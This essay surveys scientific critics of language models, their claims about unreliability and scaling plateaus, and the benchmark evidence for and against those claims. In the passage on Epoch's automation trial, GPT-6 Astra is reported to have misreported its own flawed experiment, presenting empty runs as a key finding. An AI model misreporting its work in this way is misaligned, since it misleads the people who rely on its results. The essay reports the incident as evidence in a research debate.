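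In 2026, language models proved at least one open conjecture, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only pass on what people already know, as a library does. Gopnik can reply that mathematics needs no experiments on the physical world, and that her comparison was mainly about how children learn from such experiments. That is reasonable, but narrower than the contrast between imitation and innovation in the title of the 2023 paper.

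### Guest and van Rooij refuse

Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, cognitive scientists at Radboud University, think their colleagues should not treat language models as models of the mind. In a 2023 paper, Guest and Andrea Martin argued that much of the research that does so rests on a logical mistake. Researchers assume that a network that worked like the brain would match the brain's activity, and then conclude from a match that the network works like the brain. But a network could match the activity while working differently, just as a quartz watch can show the same time as a grandfather clock without having a pendulum.

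A match may still support a theory without proving it. How strongly it does so depends on how likely the match would be if the network did not work like the brain. Centaur strengthens Guest and Martin's case, because a flexible enough network can fit the results of nearly any experiment if it trains on similar ones. A good fit is therefore expected whether or not the network works like the brain, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Tuckute's sentences are better evidence, because it was less obvious that they would work.

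Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made a bolder claim in "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" (2024). They imagined an engineer with examples of human behavior who wants a program, no larger than some limit, that will behave appropriately in new situations noticeably more often than chance. They proved that no practical method can always find such a program when one exists, unless a standard assumption in computer science is false. As the situations become more complex, the search time grows too fast for even enormous computers. They concluded that existing AI systems are at best "decoys" that look like human minds.

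The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof covers methods that must work for every possible pattern of behavior, including patterns designed to be as hard to learn as possible. Human behavior may be much easier to learn, and a particular kind of network may suit it. Similarly, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through every possible set of towns, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day. This objection seems decisive against using the theorem to make forecasts about language models. The theorem could still be a useful warning against assuming that more data must eventually produce a human mind.

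Van Rooij was studying which theories of thought demand impossible amounts of computation long before ChatGPT, so she did not invent the argument to explain away its success. She and Guest want researchers in psychology to use computational models to find out whether a theory is coherent and what follows from it, which researchers cannot do with a system that nobody understands.

Some researchers refuse to use language models even as tools. In *Revisiting generative AI in psycholinguistics* (2026), a psycholinguist complains that a growing number of colleagues rely on commercial systems whose data and workings they cannot inspect. The same question can get a different answer the next day, and a company can change its model before anyone repeats the experiment. These are good reasons not to build a study on ChatGPT, but they apply much less to GPT-2 or Llama, which researchers can download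 and keep. The paper also objects to the environmental damage and the loss of jobs for research assistants, and someone could refuse for those reasons while accepting that networks have learned grammar. A researcher's refusal to use the models therefore reveals little about their theory of how the mind works, and neither does a decision to have ChatGPT write the test sentences.

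## From inability to unreliability

Lake and Baroni trained a small network on invented words, and it interpreted one phrase correctly far more often when the new color was green than when it was yellow. It would be odd to say that the network couldn't interpret the phrase, but it didn't do so reliably. Much of the criticism of language models since 2023 has likewise shifted from claiming that they can't do a task to claiming that they can't do it reliably.

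Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds across repeated attempts and small variations of a task it can do. A critic who calls a model unreliable at multiplication has therefore conceded that it can multiply. This is a large concession for anyone who had argued from theory, because a network that lacked something multiplication requires should not multiply new numbers correctly even half the time. Unreliability is also a matter of degree, so the claim means little without an error rate.

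Unreliability can still reveal how a system works. Someone who knows long multiplication occasionally makes mistakes, but does no worse when the problem is about kiwis instead of apples. If a model's accuracy falls when a detail irrelevant to the method changes, the model has probably learned something other than the method. A critic who argues this way still has a theory about the network, and can test it by looking at which errors the network makes.

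### One mistake in a hundred

Yann LeCun reached a pessimistic conclusion from arithmetic alone. In talks from 2023 onwards, he argued that models that write one token at a time are "doomed". Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error at each step, is 1%, the model succeeds 37% of the time over 100 steps and about once in 23,000 attempts over 1,000 steps. LeCun said in his slides that nobody could fix this without a major redesign, and he later left Meta to work on other designs.

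The formula assumes that errors are independent, as LeCun acknowledged to Lex Fridman in 2024, and that they are never corrected. The second assumption matters more. If the model, or the software around it, corrects 95% of the errors, only 0.05% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about 61% of the time.

| Errors repaired (1% of steps go wrong) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
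|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | almost never |
| 95% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing errors doesn't eliminate the exponential decline. Even with 95% of errors caught, a model almost never gets through 10,000 steps. But repair can make the decline start much later, and how much later depends on engineering. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has millions of lines and would have been hopeless if every mistake had stayed in.

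### Half the time on a five-hour task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of a little under an hour. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had one of 4 hours and 50 minutes by METR's estimate (explained by a METR researcher in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure rate per minute of task length, a model would finish a task that long only about 2% of the time. Models must therefore have become much better at avoiding errors or repairing them.

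A model that succeeds only half the time is not reliable, however. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. On that assumption, Opus 4.5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about four minutes or less. Even that figure may be too high, because on the same assumption the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about an hour and a half, while METR's own estimate was 27 minutes.

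The length of task that leading models can complete has been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the 99% horizon grows at the same pace, it should reach any given length about two years after the 50% horizon does. On this estimate, someone who needs a dependable model has to wait about two years longer than someone who only wants to see whether a model can do the job. LeCun's formula would then describe only a delay, which is a much weaker claim than he made.

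The delay may be longer for work that is hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that progress continued on tasks that software can check, but models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. A model can fix an error only if something reveals it. A crash reveals a program's error immediately, but a model may not detect the flaws in a study it designed.

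### Multiplication, kiwis and disks

Between 2023 and 2025, three well-known studies tested where models break down as a task gets longer or its details change. In the first, Nouha Dziri, Yejin Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at problems of the sizes it had practiced and failed at larger ones. They concluded that these networks match pieces of a calculation to pieces they have seen before, and that errors compound as problems grow.

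That was a fair description of those models, but it was not a limit on neural networks in general. In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. They first had it write out the steps, then gradually removed the steps from its training. Deng also found that the reasoning model o1 did reasonably well up to about nine digits, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four. Each of these systems still began to fail when the numbers got long enough, as one would expect from Dziri and colleagues' explanation. But people also fail as the numbers get longer, and most can't multiply four-digit numbers without paper.

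In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a set of templates made from grade-school word problems, which let them change the names and numbers in a problem without changing how to solve it. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, especially when the numbers changed. The researchers then added remarks that sounded relevant but weren't. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five from the total. Such remarks lowered scores by up to 65%, and o1-preview, one of the best models then available, lost about 17%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate the reasoning in their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

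Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied that many of the smaller declines could be due to chance, and that the templates tended to produce larger numbers than the original problems, which made the arithmetic harder. The kiwi problem is better evidence, but the study did not test people. Schoolchildren nearly always need every number in a word problem, so they learn to use numbers even when they are irrelevant. When French researchers told primary-school pupils around 1980 that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters of them worked out an age.

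In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues published "The Illusion of Thinking", also from Apple, which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that size they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Telling them the method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

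The study had a serious flaw. In another of its puzzles, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. The study marked the models wrong for not solving versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but these have no solution, as the researcher Alex Lawsen pointed out in a half-joking reply with Claude as co-author. Lawsen also objected that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles need more moves than a model has room to write. This objection is weaker, because the models were already failing on puzzles whose solutions would have fit.

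The sudden collapse is also weaker evidence than it looked. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. A player who understands the puzzle equally well at every size, but makes on average one uncorrected error per thousand moves, will solve seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks less than 2% of the time. The models gained nothing from being told the method and gave up early, which is better evidence that something was wrong with how they worked.

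Five months later, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no special training in reasoning. They asked for one move at a time and repeated each question until one answer was far enough ahead of the others. People had broken up the puzzle and supplied the strategy, so the result doesn't show that the model could have planned the solution. But it refutes the idea that a system built from an error-prone language model must fail at long tasks.

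Voting works only if the model makes different mistakes on different attempts. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three attempts will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. If it repeats the same mistakes on every attempt, the majority will still be wrong 1% of the time.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its test has 544 questions that are supposed to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations that change details like names or layout. Models answer without tools.

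The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. The top five averaged 86% on this measure, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91% of questions correctly on a single try but scored only 63% on whole families.

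These results contradict LeCun's assumption of independence. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single tries right, so if its errors had been independent, it would have got all sixteen tries right only 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions, which it nearly always got wrong. Repeating those questions or taking a vote among its answers would hardly help. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

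A model that fails one question in a family of four variations usually gets the other three right every time, so it can hardly lack the ability being tested. Different companies' models also tend to fail on the same question, so the failures aren't random. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. Something about that question misled them, and nobody knew beforehand which question it would be.

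Rewording and renumbering do much less damage than they did in 2024. On the mathematics and rule-following families, GPT-6.2 Astra got all sixteen answers right 98% of the time. Models still sometimes answer a changed riddle as if it were the famous version, but this accounts for only 8% of wrong answers, while visual errors account for 73%. Written reasoning helps mainly with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score for sixteen in a row rose from 55% to 98% in mathematics, but only from 67% to 70% in vision.

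Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the test doesn't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. The test was also harder for people than its name suggests. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper and got 80% right. The researchers dropped questions that fewer than three of the four could answer. People got 91% of the remaining questions right, less than any of the top five models. Nobody asked them to answer the same question four times, so there is no human score for sixteen correct answers in a row.

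People and models also did badly on different tasks. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but were good at counting objects, which the models did poorly. This supports part of James Fodor's argument in *Line Goes Up?* (2025) against judging models by their test scores. Fodor, a researcher in Melbourne (not the philosopher Jerry Fodor), argues that people fail because of lapses of attention or limited memory, whereas models fail because they have learned superficial rules of thumb. The errors on the altered riddles fit this description, but many of the others look more like lapses, since in 40% of the cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

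### Work that an employer would send back

A model can also be consistent and still not good enough. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand as it would grade an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports that none of six models met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

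In an earlier round in October, GPT-6 Astra made an error that such a score can hide. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how it ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A careful employee might make the first mistake but would probably notice it on seeing the results.

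Critics often cite results like these as evidence of unreliability, but if no model produces acceptable work on any task, the results are closer to evidence for the old complaint that models can't do something. It also isn't quite true that no model succeeds. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, from the October round because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that removes tasks once models can do them will always make models look incapable.

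Another test counts only whole jobs that a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent at first completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects as well as a paid professional, and that Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%.

### Can an agent be consistent and useless?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who have done some of the most careful work on agent reliability, don't base their argument on a theory of what networks can't learn. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use ideas from aircraft and nuclear reactor engineering to assess whether an agent behaves the same way each time, still works when instructions are reworded or tools are faulty, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does. They tested 15 models, released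 between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer-service tasks and on general assistance such as looking things up online. Over that period, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely in general assistance.

Part of this result comes from how the study defines consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is

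(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts or fails in all five scores 1, while one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. This separates consistency from ability, as Rabanser and colleagues intended, but it also means that a model that gets better at a hard task will at first become less consistent. As the success rate p rises from 0 to one half, the score falls from 1 to 0, and it returns to 1 only when the agent always succeeds. A model with a low score may therefore be halfway to mastering the task. Rabanser and colleagues also found that small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so, and this scoring method may be part of the reason.

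The other measures don't have this problem, and some of them improved a good deal. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence more closely matched their accuracy. They improved only modestly at handling rewording. On the general tasks, they got no better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong, and some of the latest models got worse. Critics could base their argument on this last result, since users can tolerate many errors if they know which answers to check.

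### How reliable is reliable enough?

Some critics worried about reliability long before ChatGPT. Gary Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* warned that networks confuse facts about one individual with facts about similar ones. If a network learned that Marcus's Aunt Esther had won the lottery, it might conclude that women who resembled her had won it too. Chatbots make very similar mistakes when they invent details of a person's life. In early 2020 Marcus called for AI that "can be counted on to apply what it knows", as one would expect of an ordinary adult. He therefore didn't invent the objection to explain away later successes. But his early warnings don't save his argument that language models lack understanding, which he based on GPT-2's failures on prompts about frogs and dry cleaning.

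An ordinary adult's performance is at least a measurable threshold, and the best models seem to have passed it on the text questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Marcus applied a higher standard to the Tower of Hanoi in 2025. He accepted that many people would fail with eight disks, but replied that we build computers to do better. That is a sensible standard for a product, but if people who can reason also fail the puzzle, failing it is poor evidence that a system can't reason.

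Terms like Fodor's "robust competence" can't be tested on a model until someone specifies an error rate. Rabanser and colleagues come closer to doing so. They propose that an organization set minimum scores before it lets an agent work unsupervised, with higher minimums for more independent agents. They leave the numbers to the organization, which is reasonable because a wrong restaurant recommendation matters less than a wrong refund. For comparison, they mention the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No pilot could meet that standard alone. Airlines approach it with second pilots, checklists and spare parts, so a model's place in such a system matters as much as its own error rate.

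Averages can also mislead people choosing a system. Econlib describes a 2026 model by the economist Joshua Gans in which scaling raises the average quality of answers but leaves scattered gaps. Users know the average but not where the gaps are, and they are most likely to run into one where they most need help. For example, a law firm may know that an AI system reviews 95% of contracts correctly but not which contracts to reread.

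A critic could turn this into a testable claim. Suppose a firm gives a model and its junior lawyers the same thousand contracts and asks both to mark the clauses they are unsure about. The critic could predict that the model will make a greater number of serious errors than the lawyers in the clauses left unmarked, and name a year by which it would be fair to repeat the test. If the model makes fewer, the critic should stop calling it too unreliable for that job, even if it still fails at simple tasks such as counting coffee mugs.

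## Predictions that scaling would stop working

A critic can call today's models unreliable and still expect next year's to be better. Other skeptics predicted that improvement would slow down or that language models would turn out to be a dead end. The researchers who scaled the models had also expected one kind of slowdown and had published formulas for it.

### A formula with diminishing returns

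A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size, training data or computation. Loss measures how little probability the network gave, on average, to the actual next token, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early formulas in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In one of them, ten times as much computation cuts the loss by only about 11%.

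Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and proposed this formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the penalty for the network's limited size, and the third is the penalty for its limited training data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the penalties shrink.

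Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the software had stopped fitting the formula too early. The losses below use their corrected values: E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The last column converts each loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the network just as uncertain.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Improvement | Equally likely tokens |
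|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | – | 12.6 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.40 | 8.4 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 | 0.18 | 7.1 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.88 | 0.08 | 6.5 |

Each row takes about 100 times as much computation as the one above it, and each improvement is less than half the previous one. A company that paid for the last step and gained only 0.08 would not have hit a wall, because the formula predicts exactly that. It would have hit one if the loss had stopped falling while the formula still predicted a decline. (The last two rows go well beyond the models used to fit the formula, which had up to about 16 billion parameters.)

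Small improvements in loss can still matter a lot. A drop of 0.08 per token makes the actual text of a 100-token paragraph about three thousand times as probable. A slightly more accurate model can also be much more likely to finish a long task, because errors compound.

The formula also can't show how close the largest models are to the minimum loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that minimum, E, at 1.69. The corrected estimate of 1.82 has a standard error of 0.03, which is about half the distance between the loss in the last row and the minimum. Their fitting method was still "widely used" in October 2026, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

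### Four kinds of plateau

People who say AI has reached a plateau may be talking about training loss, benchmark scores, commercial returns or progress towards general intelligence. Any of these can level off while the others don't.

Outsiders can seldom check whether training loss has plateaued, because companies rarely publish the losses of their largest models. In late 2024 the evidence was mostly rumor and remarks by insiders. Gary Marcus said in Leah Hoffmann's interview "Not on the Best Path" that companies doing big training runs were not getting the results they expected. That may be true, but a product can disappoint a company even when its loss is exactly what the formula predicted.

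Public benchmark scores flatten when a test becomes too easy. A model that scores 98% can gain only two more points, however much it improves. A plateau in the models' abilities would also show up on new, harder tests, but in 2026 the best scores on Chollet's games rose from under 1% to over 80% within nine months.

A commercial plateau means that companies spend more on better models than they can earn from them. LeCun has warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless the companies raise their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). Marcus has argued that if scaling ran out, many companies would end up with similar models and start a price war. Both happened, but this is poor evidence of a technical limit, because both would also happen if models were improving quickly and rivals could copy each advance within months.

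Progress towards general intelligence has no agreed measure. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared early AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon, where the climber makes steady progress but will never arrive. LeCun and Richard Sutton mean something similar when they call language models a dead end. Rising scores can't refute them directly, but they should be able to say roughly how far language models can get before progress stops.

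### Marcus's wall

Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) gave the predicted plateau its most famous name. He called scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever" and wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited DeepMind research on models larger than GPT-3, which found that scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also objected that predicting words did not measure comprehension.

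Marcus was right that scaling laws are not laws of nature, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the same in late 2024. But in August 2022, five months after Marcus's essay, OpenAI showed Bill Gates GPT-4, which Marcus calls a huge advance. Marcus says he had been agnostic about how many more leaps there would be.

The essay's wording allows for another leap, but not for near-certainty that one was coming. Suppose it implies a 20% to 40% chance of one, and advocates of scaling would have said 80%. A reader who was 80% confident in the essay's thesis should have lowered that confidence to between 50% and 67% after the leap. Marcus instead described what happened as "broadly consistent with the warnings I issued there".

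In February 2025, Marcus argued in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that events had vindicated his 2022 article. He conceded that the article "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work", but said it had been "bang on" in most other respects. Deep Research, which OpenAI had just released, searches the web and writes long reports. The concession matters more than he suggested, because in 2022 he had complained that GPT-3 could not "integrate information from basic web searches". A deep-learning system could now do this, though it still made up some facts.

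### Sixteen out of seventeen

Marcus publishes dated predictions and admits to some of his misses, which few people on either side do. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, published at the end of 2024, he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who had just valued OpenAI at over $150 billion. He then made 17 predictions with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. A year later, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct but gave no count for the other eight. If "high confidence" meant about 95%, he should have expected to get about 16 right.

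The score is better evidence of his judgment than of his theory. Nine of the 17 predictions are that something "will continue", such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or light regulation in the United States, and many advocates of scaling would have agreed. His prediction that there would be no AGI in 2025 contradicted Elon Musk, but it was hardly bold. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* put the chance of AGI that year at 4%, though with only a few months left.

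A sample of the 25 shows how the riskier predictions did.

| Prediction for 2025 | Confidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents will be far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses | High | Mostly right, but programming was a large exception |
| Valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall | Medium | Wrong: OpenAI's had reached $500 billion by October |
| Generative AI may play an important part in a large cyberattack | Low | Arguably right: Anthropic reported in November that Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about 30 organizations |
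| There could be no "GPT-5 level" leap | Low | Disputed: OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and Marcus found it underwhelming |

Marcus was less careful between his annual reviews. In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason*, Marcus (2025) wrote in April that all 25 predictions seemed to be on track. He pointed out that Nvidia's shares had fallen by a third that year, and cited a study in which models did badly on problems from mathematical olympiads. The study described that spring's models fairly, but in July reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In October Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

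Marcus's predictions for 2026 included no AGI that year or the next, household robots that were mostly demonstrations, and more work on alternatives such as world models. The last has come true. For example, AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes a researcher who turned to AI for the physical world because, in his eighth year of studying language models, he felt he was hitting a dead end. Marcus also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year the bubble peaked, but added that valuations "may go up before they fall". Because he gave no date for the fall, a rise in valuations can't disprove his prediction.

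Marcus (2025) made one of his best predictions in February 2025, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. He wrote that giving models more time to reason would help in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate plenty of verified data, but would probably work less well in the open-ended real world. METR and Epoch AI both found something like this pattern in 2026. The prediction is useful because it gives a reason to expect progress in some areas and not others. However, it fits a theory of uneven progress much better than the claim that progress would hit a wall.

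### Did anyone doubt more than "pure scaling"?

Marcus now says he was criticizing "pure scaling", which he defines as adding data and computation to existing designs. On that definition he has a good case, and GPT-4.5's low score on Chollet's puzzles supports it. Marcus also quoted the engineer Andriy Burkov's observation that Meta's Llama 4, with two trillion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, was no better than smaller reasoning models.

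But the 2022 title refers to deep learning, a much broader target. Reasoning models are also deep learning. Reinforcement learning trains the same kind of network by having it attempt problems and making successful attempts more likely. (Marcus counts some of these methods as symbolic, which is a separate dispute.) If deep learning had hit a wall in 2022, training the same kind of network differently should not have enabled it to do research mathematics.

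The new methods also improve with scale. When OpenAI announced o1, it reported that the model's scores on a mathematics contest rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation when answering. Returns diminish here too, since o3 needed far more computation for its higher score on Chollet's puzzles. Marcus accepted in 2025 that the approach was working "to some degree", at least for a while.

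Whether this progress supports the advocates of scaling depends on what they had said beforehand. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* recommended search and learning because they keep improving with more computation, and o1 uses more of both. Advocates who had relied on Sutton's essay could therefore claim some credit, but those who had relied only on the formula for loss could not.

Another weakness of the defence is that developers nearly always change something besides size between one model and the next. Even ChatGPT depended on people ranking its answers. If any such change means that a success doesn't count, no model that a company is likely to build could disprove the claim that pure scaling will fail.

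### LeCun leaves for the physical world

Yann LeCun's alternative to language models is a world model, which predicts what will happen next if someone takes a particular action:

next state = f(current state, action)

A system with such a model can plan by trying out actions inside it and choosing the one with the best predicted result. LeCun thinks text is unusually easy to predict because the next token comes from a fixed list, so a network can give each one a probability. The next moment of a video has too many possibilities for that, and a network that tried to predict the position of every leaf on a windy day would waste capacity on unpredictable details. He therefore wants networks to predict a summary of the scene that leaves such details out. He published this plan in June 2022, before ChatGPT's success could have prompted it.

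LeCun later left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. At a conference in July 2026, he explained why he thinks language models are a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He was raising a billion dollars for the company that summer, so he has a financial interest in being right, as do the people he criticizes.

In Seoul on October 12, 2026, LeCun said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He also said that language had turned out to be easy for machines, and that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which he described as tasks with predictable sequences. This is a large concession from LeCun, who had called such models "doomed" because their errors accumulate. Errors should accumulate in long programs and proofs as much as anywhere.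 "Predictable" also poorly describes a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859. A better explanation for the models' success at programming and mathematics is that software can check each step.

LeCun's evidence for a gap was that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours. The comparison leaves out the teenager's sixteen or so years of seeing and moving. It is also weak evidence against language models in particular, because developers train self-driving cars largely on camera and sensor data rather than text. It does support his view that the physical world is hard for AI. His forecast would be testable if he named a household task that a robot with a world model will be able to do by some date and a robot based on a language model will not.

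### Sutton's dead end

Richard Sutton, whose essay many advocates of scaling cite, also thinks that language models are a dead end. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he gave three main reasons. First, a language model learns what a person would say, but an intelligent system has to learn what will happen. Second, the model has no goal in the world, so nothing defines what is right or wrong for it to say. Third, it stops learning when training ends, so unexpected events do not change it. He wants systems that act, observe the results and learn from them continually, as a squirrel does.

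Patel replied that a model that had won gold at the mathematical olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. He suggested developers could start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton said mathematics was different, because the solver can work out the consequences of its assumptions without observing the world. He saw no reason in principle why starting from human knowledge must be bad, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". He was presumably thinking of cases like Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and its successor AlphaZero surpassed it without them.

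Reasoning models are a partial counterexample, since they start from human text and then improve by reinforcement learning, the method Sutton pioneered. A system that learns from experience alone may still beat them, as AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo, but reasoning models have already gone much further than "a dead end" would suggest.

*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, in July 2026. He founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they exploited enormous computation but depend on a finite internet. He argues that artificially generated text would not help enough, because the world is vastly more complicated than any program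 people write to imitate it. According to the interview's introduction, he thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

Javed's position in the interview is milder. He doesn't object to training a model on as much text as developers want, as long as it keeps learning afterwards. He also mentions two models from the programming company Cursor that learn, though inefficiently, from how people use them. If developers can add continual learning to a language model, its absence is not a reason to abandon language models.

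According to *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026), Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that month that AI had become very useful, but that learning from human data had reached its limit and could not produce new knowledge. Two months earlier, however, an OpenAI reasoning model had solved the unit distance problem. Sutton could credit reinforcement learning for that result, but his criticism would then apply only to models trained purely on human data, which the leading companies no longer build. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports that he also said AGI might take five, ten or even twenty years.

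Marcus cites Sutton's doubts about language models as support for his own, but he wants engineers to build in more of what people know about reasoning, while Sutton thinks they have already relied on such knowledge too much. If language models failed, that would not show whether Marcus or Sutton was right.

### What the advocates got wrong

Advocates of scaling also made bad forecasts. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. In January 2026 he said it might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. He kept the prediction and moved the date, which is Tetlock's "off on timing" defence. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The same post listed smarter memory and new kinds of data among the remaining work, so even he did not quite mean that size alone was enough.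 But anyone who took the slogan literally should have been surprised by how much reinforcement learning added.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, revised his view more openly. In March 2023 he disputed the claim, in conversation with Patel, that next-token prediction could never surpass human performance. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted another age of research from 2026. He thought a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

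A hundredfold increase is one row of the table above, so he was lowering his estimate of what the next row would be worth, not disputing the formula. His forecast is specific, but outsiders can't yet test it because companies changed their training methods while increasing computation. He also runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that depends on research mattering more than size.

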